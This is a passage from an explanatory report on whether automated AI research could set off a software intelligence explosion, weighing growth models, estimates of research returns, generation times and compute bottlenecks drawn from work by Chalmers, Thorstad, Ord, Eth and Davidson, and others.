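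Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers have learned to filter out bad text, choose better text and generate their own, and models trained on this data need less compute to reach the same performance. If this is right, further gains depend on data continuing to improve, and they will shrink as the easy improvements are used up.

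The usual measure of algorithmic efficiency rises whether a developer improves the training method or the training text, so it cannot show how much each contributes. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, isolates the effect of methods by having everyone train a small model on the same text until it reaches the same loss. The record time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about three minutes in early 2025. Better methods alone can therefore still bring large gains, though perhaps not at the scale of the largest models. The contest also tests only the prediction of ordinary text, and data may matter more for skills that such text seldom shows, such as working through a long programming task.

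### What slower compute growth would do

In November 2025 Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown would delay progress. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve as companies spend more compute on experiments. This gives:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

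Here γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to theirs. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. If compute had grown half as fast on a logarithmic scale, for example twofold a year instead of fourfold, each doubling would have taken about 14 months.

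Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes several sizes of language model trained with the same methods. Across a ten-thousandfold range of compute, horizons rose with compute roughly as predicted, but the largest language models did somewhat worse than predicted. Much of this gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for Meta having trained small and large Llama models on the same text. The larger ones had too little training text for their size, a small example of how a shortage of data can limit performance.

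The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. If the earlier trend continued, an AI system would complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50 per cent reliability, in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. At 80 per cent reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the progress needed would have to come after growth slows.

Time horizons have since grown faster than the old trend of doubling every seven months. That trend would have multiplied the horizon by 3.3 in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, but even the bottom of METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is more than six times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. Faster growth in compute does not explain the difference, because OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, much as it had the year before. Either the gains from reinforcement learning are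 temporary, or progress depends less closely on compute than the model assumes.

The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems could speed up research by doing it themselves. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. In an appendix they add human researchers to the model, and the result stays the same as long as their number grows at the same rate as compute. But if AI systems could do the researchers' work, research effort could grow much faster than the supply of chips.

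## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

When AI systems do AI research, each improvement supplies more or better researchers, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries, which makes the next one harder to find. Good assumed that the first effect would outweigh the second. Philosophers have debated that assumption, and economists have modeled it with an equation whose outcome depends on two exponents.

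### Good's step in words

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stated the premises that Good left implicit. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
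3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise applies only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision not to build these machines. Chalmers supports premise 2 by arguing that people will probably create AI with a method they can improve, such as a learning algorithm. Human reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't such a method, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children.

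Premise 3 is Good's step, which each new machine repeats. It works only if the gains stay the same size. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If a 10 per cent gain instead leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines improve for ever but their total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

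Chalmers thinks self-improvement is more likely to bring large gains than shrinking ones. He argues that Alan Turing's design ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Even if the gains did shrink, faster hardware could make up for some of the loss, because a machine that thinks a hundred times as fast as a human does a century of thinking in a year.

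The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults in the Turing example. First, it is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so a sceptic can accept it and still expect later gains to shrink. Second, intelligence is not the same as skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers had allowed for this second point, because his argument also works with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. Thorstad answers that Turing's computers could not design anything. That answer is much weaker now that models do part of the work of building their successors, but the objection about a single early case still holds.

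Thorstad also cites evidence that gains usually shrink. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars that companies spent on research, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He expects AI researchers to face the same decline, because greater skill does not replace the easy discoveries that have already been made.

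Past acceleration does not guarantee further acceleration. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and according to a famous 1960 calculation, it would reach infinity in 2026 if the pattern continued. In a 2019 United Nations projection, it levels off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Unlike a new drug or crop, however, a better AI system can join the research. Even if ideas become harder to find, the supply of researchers may grow fast enough to compensate, so the dispute is about whether that supply or the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster.

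*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses simple arithmetic to show how self-improvement can speed up or fade. In its example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After these first two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, two researchers need 3 months for the first and four researchers need 4.5 months for the second, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If those doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

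### The growth model

Economists describe the same race with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers getting in one another's way, for example by running the same experiment. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because 2^0.6 is about 1.52.

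The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If the number of researchers is fixed, growth in A slows for any β above zero. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by 29 per cent. For A to grow at a steady rate, the number of researchers must also grow at a steady rate, with λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A. A then doubles λ/β times each time research effort doubles, and this ratio is r, the returns to research.

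Now let AI systems do all the research. Running one AI researcher takes a certain amount of computation, and better methods reduce it, so the number of researchers is compute times efficiency, L = C · A. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With compute C fixed, raising A has two opposing effects on its own growth. More efficient software lets the same compute run more researchers, which contributes the λ, but it also leaves harder problems, which contributes the −β. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress speeds up by itself. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, progress fades. The condition λ > β is the same as r > 1.

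Ord's threshold is also r = 1, but his r is the whole exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt, 1 + λ − β. The two versions of r both equal 1 when λ = β and generally differ otherwise. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for instance, Ord's r is 1.3 and the returns to research are 2.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. The results for several values of β are:

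| β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.81 | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.933 | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 5 years | never |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 10 years | never |

With β = 0.5, the doublings take 6 months, 5.6 months, 5.2 months and so on, each 0.933 times as long as the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is 0.5 / (1 − 0.933), or about 7.5 years. With β = 0.3, the total is about 2.7 years. With β = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

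A loop that fades can still produce a great deal of progress first. Eth and Davidson suppose that automated researchers need one month for the first doubling of AI software. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly thirtyfold improvement in a little under a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and even infinitely many doublings would take less than three months in total. These figures assume that extra researchers do not hinder one another (λ = 1). With λ = 0.6 and r still at 3, each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last, compared with 0.63 in their calculation. So r determines whether progress speeds up, and both r and λ affect how sharply it does.

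The model simplifies by using one number for efficiency in both training and running AI systems, and by leaving out the experiments that researchers need chips for. It also describes an increase in the number of AI researchers but not in their quality, which is why Ord would call the result a labour explosion. He treats the model as a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Eth and Davidson allow for this by counting a gain in ability as a doubling if it adds as much research output as doubling the number of copies would.

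### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues generalise the condition to any number of feedback loops. They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1 per cent. They multiply the elasticities in each loop to get its strength, then add up the strengths of all the loops that lead from efficiency back to the pace of improvement. Progress speeds up by itself if the total is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

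The growth model has two such loops. Existing methods affect the pace of improvement by changing how hard the next improvement is, with an elasticity of 1 − β. They also determine how many AI researchers the chips can run, with an elasticity of 1, and the number of researchers affects the pace with an elasticity of λ. The total elasticity is 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

The rule becomes useful when the chain has more links. Suppose β is 0.8, so the direct loop contributes 0.2, and that 1 per cent more efficiency makes models 0.5 per cent more capable, while 1 per cent more capability speeds up research by 1.2 per cent. This second loop contributes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, so the total is 0.8 and progress fades. Because the effects multiply, one weak link weakens the whole loop. If better algorithms did not improve a model's ability to do research, the loop would contribute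 nothing, however useful capable models were in the laboratory.

AI progress can also feed back through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more training compute, which makes AI more capable. If 1 per cent more capability raises revenue by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more training compute raises capability by 0.6 per cent, this loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive for the combined system, the algorithmic loop counts as 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The two add up to 1.05, which is above the threshold of 1, so loops that would each fade alone can accelerate together. The economic loop is slower, though, because it requires building more chips.

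Elasticities can also change as progress continues, so acceleration may be temporary. Suppose a training run has two steps that each use half the computation, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts total computation by 45 per cent, and even making it infinitely efficient cuts the total only by half. Similarly, an algorithm already at 50 per cent of its maximum possible efficiency can be improved at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary acceleration because AI will probably help most with the parts of model training where testing an idea takes few resources.

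Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar threshold in a different way. Its recursive reproduction number works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder, where feedback includes only gains that survive testing and reach the next system. When the number is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, the effect fades.

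In Burtsev's model, a company that doubles its spending makes faster progress without changing this number. Likewise, in the growth model with λ = 0.6, doubling the compute raises the growth rate by about half but leaves λ − β unchanged. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that the process feeds itself, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first look like ordinary progress. As a line of research nears its limits, further gains get so hard that the number in Burtsev's model falls back below 1, unless someone discovers a new approach.

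Burtsev's model also covers several companies that learn from one another. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work, and improvements at each add 0.4 at the other. The number for the pair is 1.1, so progress in the industry would sustain itself even though neither company's would alone, and measurements at a single company can miss this.

### How long one trip round the loop takes

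The growth model treats feedback as instant, as if half an improvement already helped to find the other half. But a company has to train a new model or install new code before it benefits, and that may take months. Ord shows that the length of this delay, called the generation time, determines whether growth can be singular, meaning that it would reach infinity in a finite time.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² every six months. In the continuous equation, A reaches infinity after six months. If A² is instead added at the end of each six-month generation, A is 2 after six months, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two and a half years, 3.3 million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A is finite on every date, because only finitely many generations come before it and each adds a finite amount. A fixed generation time has the same effect in the growth model with λ greater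 than β. Each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last, but A never becomes infinite.

Burtsev finds a related limit on how fast feedback can amplify a gain. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however much a company spends. Faster growth requires a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number.

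Reaching infinity on a finite date takes infinitely many generations, so their lengths must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Solomonoff's do, since each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The total time can grow without limit even if the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero. If the first generation takes two years, the tenth is ten times as fast and the hundredth a hundred times as fast, then the first thousand generations take 15 years, the first million take 29, and the total keeps rising. If the tenth is instead a hundred times as fast as the first and the hundredth ten thousand times, all the generations together take only about 3.3 years. Moravec noticed that a quadratic speed-up is enough to keep the total finite, but a linear one is not.

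Ord proves that singular growth requires generation times with a finite sum and gains that add up without limit. If the times shrink too slowly, even enormous gains in every generation do not reach infinity by any date. If the times shrink fast enough, small gains are enough, as long as the gains do not shrink too fast. Chalmers's example, in which gains halve from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent and so on, does not meet the second condition, because the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent. Gains of 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent, where each is 10 per cent divided by the generation number, would add up without limit. In Ord's framework, diminishing returns therefore do not rule out singular growth, but a lower limit on the generation time does.

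Most discussions of AI progress use doubling time, which can mislead on this point. In the example that went from 1 to 3.3 million, A rises 43-fold in the fourth generation, doubling every five weeks. In that example, the doubling time shrinks towards zero even though every generation still takes six months. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

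He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better pretraining run takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but those gains would soon run out without a change to the model itself.

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about training. If a method makes training 30 times as efficient, a company can use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run and a factor of 10 to train a more capable model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 0.75 times as long, they fit into eight months. They admit that efficiency a company uses to shorten runs can't also improve its models, so keeping r above 1 may not leave enough to shorten every run. Davidson's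 *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay with a spreadsheet model. If the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion lasts about three times as long as it would without retraining, and if it takes 30 days, about twice as long. He calls it a rough research note.

### What a limit on generation time would look like

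Suppose that no generation in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. At the four-year mark, when speed becomes infinite in the original example, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then keeps doubling every month, which is a 4,096-fold increase each year.

Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to go roughly as follows. At first, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. As AI systems take over more of the work, they shorten the generation time, which raises the growth rate and makes progress faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Eventually the systems approach one of the ceilings on ability, and progress levels off.

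This course depends on each generation multiplying ability by the same factor, which happens in the growth model only when λ and β are equal. If λ is greater, the gains keep rising even after the generation time stops falling. If β is greater, the gains shrink, so the fast exponential would fade before ability neared any ceiling. Even a modest version could be disruptive. Ord points out that AI systems that made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

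People living through such a rise would find it hard to tell which course they were on. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 might look like the start of singular growth, but if that pattern continued, A would stay finite on every date. Ord shows more generally that measurements over a limited range cannot show whether growth will be singular, because the answer depends on what happens at every later level of A. This is a mathematical version of Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example. Ord still counts measured returns above the threshold as evidence for an explosion, and returns below it as evidence against.

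Measurements are least informative near the threshold. In the growth model with λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of six months, the first four doublings take about 22 months if β is 0.5, 24 months if it is 0.6 and 30 months if it is 0.8. A two-month error in dating the improvements would be enough to confuse progress that is speeding up with progress that is steady.

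## Are the measured returns to AI research high enough?

In the growth model, a software intelligence explosion requires r, the returns to research, to stay above 1 once AI systems do all the research. Nobody can measure r under those conditions yet, so researchers estimate it from the years in which people did the work. When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is a simple ratio:

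r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If efficiency doubles three times in two years while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. Both growth rates are hard to measure. Most published estimates of r lie between 0.8 and 2, with wide margins of error.

### Estimates from older fields

In March 2025 Eth and Davidson collected estimates that Epoch AI had made for several kinds of software. In image recognition, the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field to represent research effort and arrived at a median r of 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson added a rough estimate of their own for algorithms in general, the last row here:

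| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles such as 3-SAT | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

For the last row, they divided the typical yearly improvement of an algorithm on large problems, 28 per cent, by the yearly growth in American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7 per cent. They warn against relying on this estimate. Chess is the only field in the table with an r below 1. It has some of the best data on progress, because engines' ratings track it year by year, but Eth and Davidson consider chess less relevant to modern AI than image recognition.

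Eth and Davidson then adjusted these estimates, which for AI mostly cover the efficiency of training. Developers also improve models after pretraining and find ways to run them faster, and these gains multiply one another, which Eth and Davidson thought might double r. New abilities that no measure of efficiency captures might double it again. Together, these adjustments put r at roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past progress had two advantages that an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips would lack. Growing computing power allowed more experiments, and each new scale of training brought easy discoveries that nobody had been able to look for before.

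Each adjustment is a factor of about two, and Eth and Davidson had no direct measurement of any of them. Their range therefore extends the same number of doublings above and below the threshold. They still think an explosion is fairly likely if fixed hardware is the only obstacle. They also note that an r above 1 would not be unusual. Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for graphics chips, though he thought both might be too high. Chip research did not explode despite these returns, because better chips did not replace the engineers who designed them.

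### Ho and Whitfill's doubts

In November 2025 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI, using the number of published papers to represent research effort. For computer vision they found an r of 1.26, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.73 to 2.09. For language models it was 1.89, with an interval of 1.07 to 3.21, whose lower end is just above the threshold of 1. The central estimate for reinforcement learning was also above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at such levels and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

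Ho and Whitfill tried a second method on OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. Its research compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, or 1.88 and 1.23 doublings. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending. For efficiency, they took a threefold improvement a year, or 1.59 doublings. This gives:

r = 1.59 / (0.67 × 1.88 + 0.33 × 1.23) = 0.96

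Estimates of r for the same field can therefore be 1.89 or 0.96, depending on whether research effort is measured by papers or by a company's staff and chips. Ho and Whitfill trust neither measure. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections (shortcuts between layers of a network) that language researchers borrowed from computer vision, while a count of one company's inputs leaves out what it learns from universities. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so a broader count would show slower growth in effort and a higher r.

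The data on results are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for language models, so they had to assume a constant pace, although reasoning models may have sped up progress. They also call earlier estimates of r unrealistic, partly because these implied that doubling the number of researchers could more than double the pace of progress.

They also doubt the growth model. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply effort by thousands within a few years. The model sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that an infinite number of them could make infinite progress in five minutes. It also ignores the quality of researchers, even though infinite copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little.

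If the supply of chips is fixed, the estimates fall further. In a simple version of the model where AI labour can partly replace experimental compute, r shrinks by the share of research that depends on compute. With a share of two-thirds, 1.89 becomes 0.63 and 1.26 becomes 0.42, both well below the threshold. The conclusion depends on how far labour can replace compute, which is unknown.

Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments rather than more statistical analysis of existing data. Researchers could train models on old and new datasets to find out how much progress comes from data alone. A company could give teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. Researchers could also test whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. But only a few companies can afford the largest runs, and they have little reason to publish the results.

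### How much must research speed up?

Cunningham and colleagues approached the problem from the other end in September 2026. They asked how much each gain in a model's ability would have to speed up research for progress to sustain itself. Their condition for this, with human labour and training compute held fixed, multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

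Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assumed that research effort also triples, because the number of staff at leading companies grows two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. The return to research, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide research spending between people and chips, but this matters little as long as both grow at about the same rate.

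They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points for each doubling. They assume that better algorithms help as much as extra compute. The smallest sufficient effect on research is then:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154, or about 15 per cent per index point

To see why, suppose that researchers double algorithmic efficiency, and the next model scores 4.5 points higher. With r at 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work, so it will arrive as quickly as the last one only if the better model has doubled research effort. A gain of about 15 per cent per point, continuously compounded, doubles effort over 4.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent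 more productive to keep up that pace.

For the actual effect they had only a rough figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI sped up engineers at all. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, the effect is:

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent per index point

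These numbers give the loop a strength of 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half the threshold. For the loop to reach it, the 16 points would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

The 9 per cent is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, because staff were judging their own productivity. The staff were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Research also needs experiments, so speeding up human work doesn't speed up research by the same amount. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, and the effect falls to 3 per cent per point.

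But an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose that the first eight points raised productivity by only 17 per cent and the other eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain. The average would still be 9 per cent, but the last eight points would each have added 15 per cent, right at the threshold. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over the whole period, but little evidence about the next few points.

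### Why one kind of progress is not enough

In a model that measures research effort as a single number, enough weak researchers are equal to one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks.

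Efficiency and capability improvements each have their own returns, and an intelligence explosion requires both to be above 1, because the slower kind of progress eventually limits the pace of research. If only efficiency improves, AI systems soon need almost no compute for the tasks they can do, but research still depends on people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow.

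For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in work per unit of compute, 0.92 on a natural logarithmic scale, by the growth in research staff, 0.86:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Capability is harder, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon as a substitute and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The next step is to work out how much research work lies beyond the horizon. From the 96 METR tasks that people have completed under timing, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to humans. The calculation is:

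capability returns = (k × s × h) / ((1 − σ) × 0.86) = 3.45

- k = 1.31 describes how quickly the amount of remaining work falls as the horizon lengthens.
- s = 0.46 is the share of the horizon's growth that comes from software, with the rest coming from extra training compute.
- h = 1.93 is the horizon's yearly growth on a logarithmic scale, equal to a doubling every 131 days.
- σ = 0.61 is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which says how easily extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others.

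The value of k is the weakest of these. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, whereas research projects last for months. When Tadepalli fits the same curve to tasks of more than one hour, k falls to 0.52. The capability returns are then about 1.4, which is still above the threshold but by a much smaller margin.

To allow for such doubts, Tadepalli gave each input a range of plausible values and ran 200,000 simulations:

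| | Baseline | 95 per cent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. His firmer result is that efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, so if an explosion fails to happen, the more likely reason is that AI labour stays too expensive, rather than that AI cannot do the tasks. At the baseline, a fall of about 6 per cent in the efficiency returns would prevent an explosion.

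The efficiency figure depends heavily on how Tadepalli combined four conflicting estimates. He gave half the weight to a study of falling prices for running open models, which implies growth of 1.17. He split the rest equally among a pretraining study (0.99), an image-recognition study (0.92) and an estimate that counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of training (0.09). Using the price study alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36, and using the last estimate alone would give 0.1. If he had counted experimental compute as a research input along with staff, the baseline would have been 0.8.

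Experimental compute does not appear anywhere else in Tadepalli's model, so a shortage of it could stop an explosion that the model allows. An AI system with better research judgment than any person could also cause an explosion that the model does not predict, because the model treats such judgment only as greater efficiency. Tadepalli calculates that knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent. An explosion occurred in 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

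### How fast do algorithms improve?

The most widely cited estimate is from a 2024 study led by Ho, which found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two other sources with similar estimates, of three to four times a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now estimates around 10 times a year for all of training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

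Researchers estimate how fast training efficiency improves in two main ways. One is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and fit a trend line through them. Few models have a known training compute, so a single pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve 5¹²-fold, or 244 million times, in a year. The other way is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho's study did this and assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times lower.

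Much of the gap between 3 and 10 arises because the lower estimate covers only pretraining, while the higher one includes later training. Ho and a co-author found that this later training improved early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests as much as using about 10 times the compute would have. Better data also count as software. In one early case, a small model that learned from a larger one kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute.

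Such copying inflates the highest estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute needed to reach each level of ability and finds that it halves every two months, or falls about 60-fold a year. This rate matters to a company or country trying to catch up. But a company cannot use copying to get past the best existing model, so the 60-fold rate is too high for calculating whether the leader's own research can sustain an explosion.

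There is also evidence for a rate below 3 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 in small training runs. Together they explained less than a tenfold gain, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain over the period. Some innovations help much more in large training runs, so part of the measured progress may have come from using more compute. Based on this work, Cunningham and colleagues report rates of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest.

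These differences are large enough to reverse the calibration's conclusion. The next table keeps the calibration's other numbers and changes only the rate of algorithmic progress. It also includes returns for research effort that quadruples each year, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if research effort triples | r if research effort quadruples | Gain in research needed per index point, if effort triples |
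|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 0.29 | 42% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 0.79 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.7 | 7% |

At 10 times a year, the gain needed is 7 per cent per point, which the rough estimate of 9 per cent would exceed. At 1.5 times a year, even a very large improvement in AI researchers would not be enough.

The 10-times row is less favourable to an explosion than it looks. If the rate of progress includes gains from training after pretraining, the measure of effort should include the work behind them, such as the billions of dollars that companies spend on outside data, and this would lower r again. Ho accepts that his higher figure makes an explosion more likely, but he thinks the dependence on training compute matters more. He has become more sceptical overall, though he still does not rule out an explosion.

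Better data would narrow these ranges, and much of it already exists inside the companies. There is little public information on the training compute of models released since 2024, and none on how much companies spend on running AI systems for research. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research compute going to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year. As an easy first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures.

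## What could hold automated AI research back?

Estimates of r treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of anything else. That assumption matters most in a software intelligence explosion, because the number of AI researchers would multiply while the stock of chips stayed the same. Researchers need chips to run experiments and good judgement to pick the ones worth running. If either stays scarce, a million automated researchers may achieve little more than a thousand would.

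### How far labour can replace compute

How far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Economists build it into a formula called the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Here the formula gives research effort Y from experimental compute K and labour L, human or AI. With equal weights on the two inputs it is:

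Y = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

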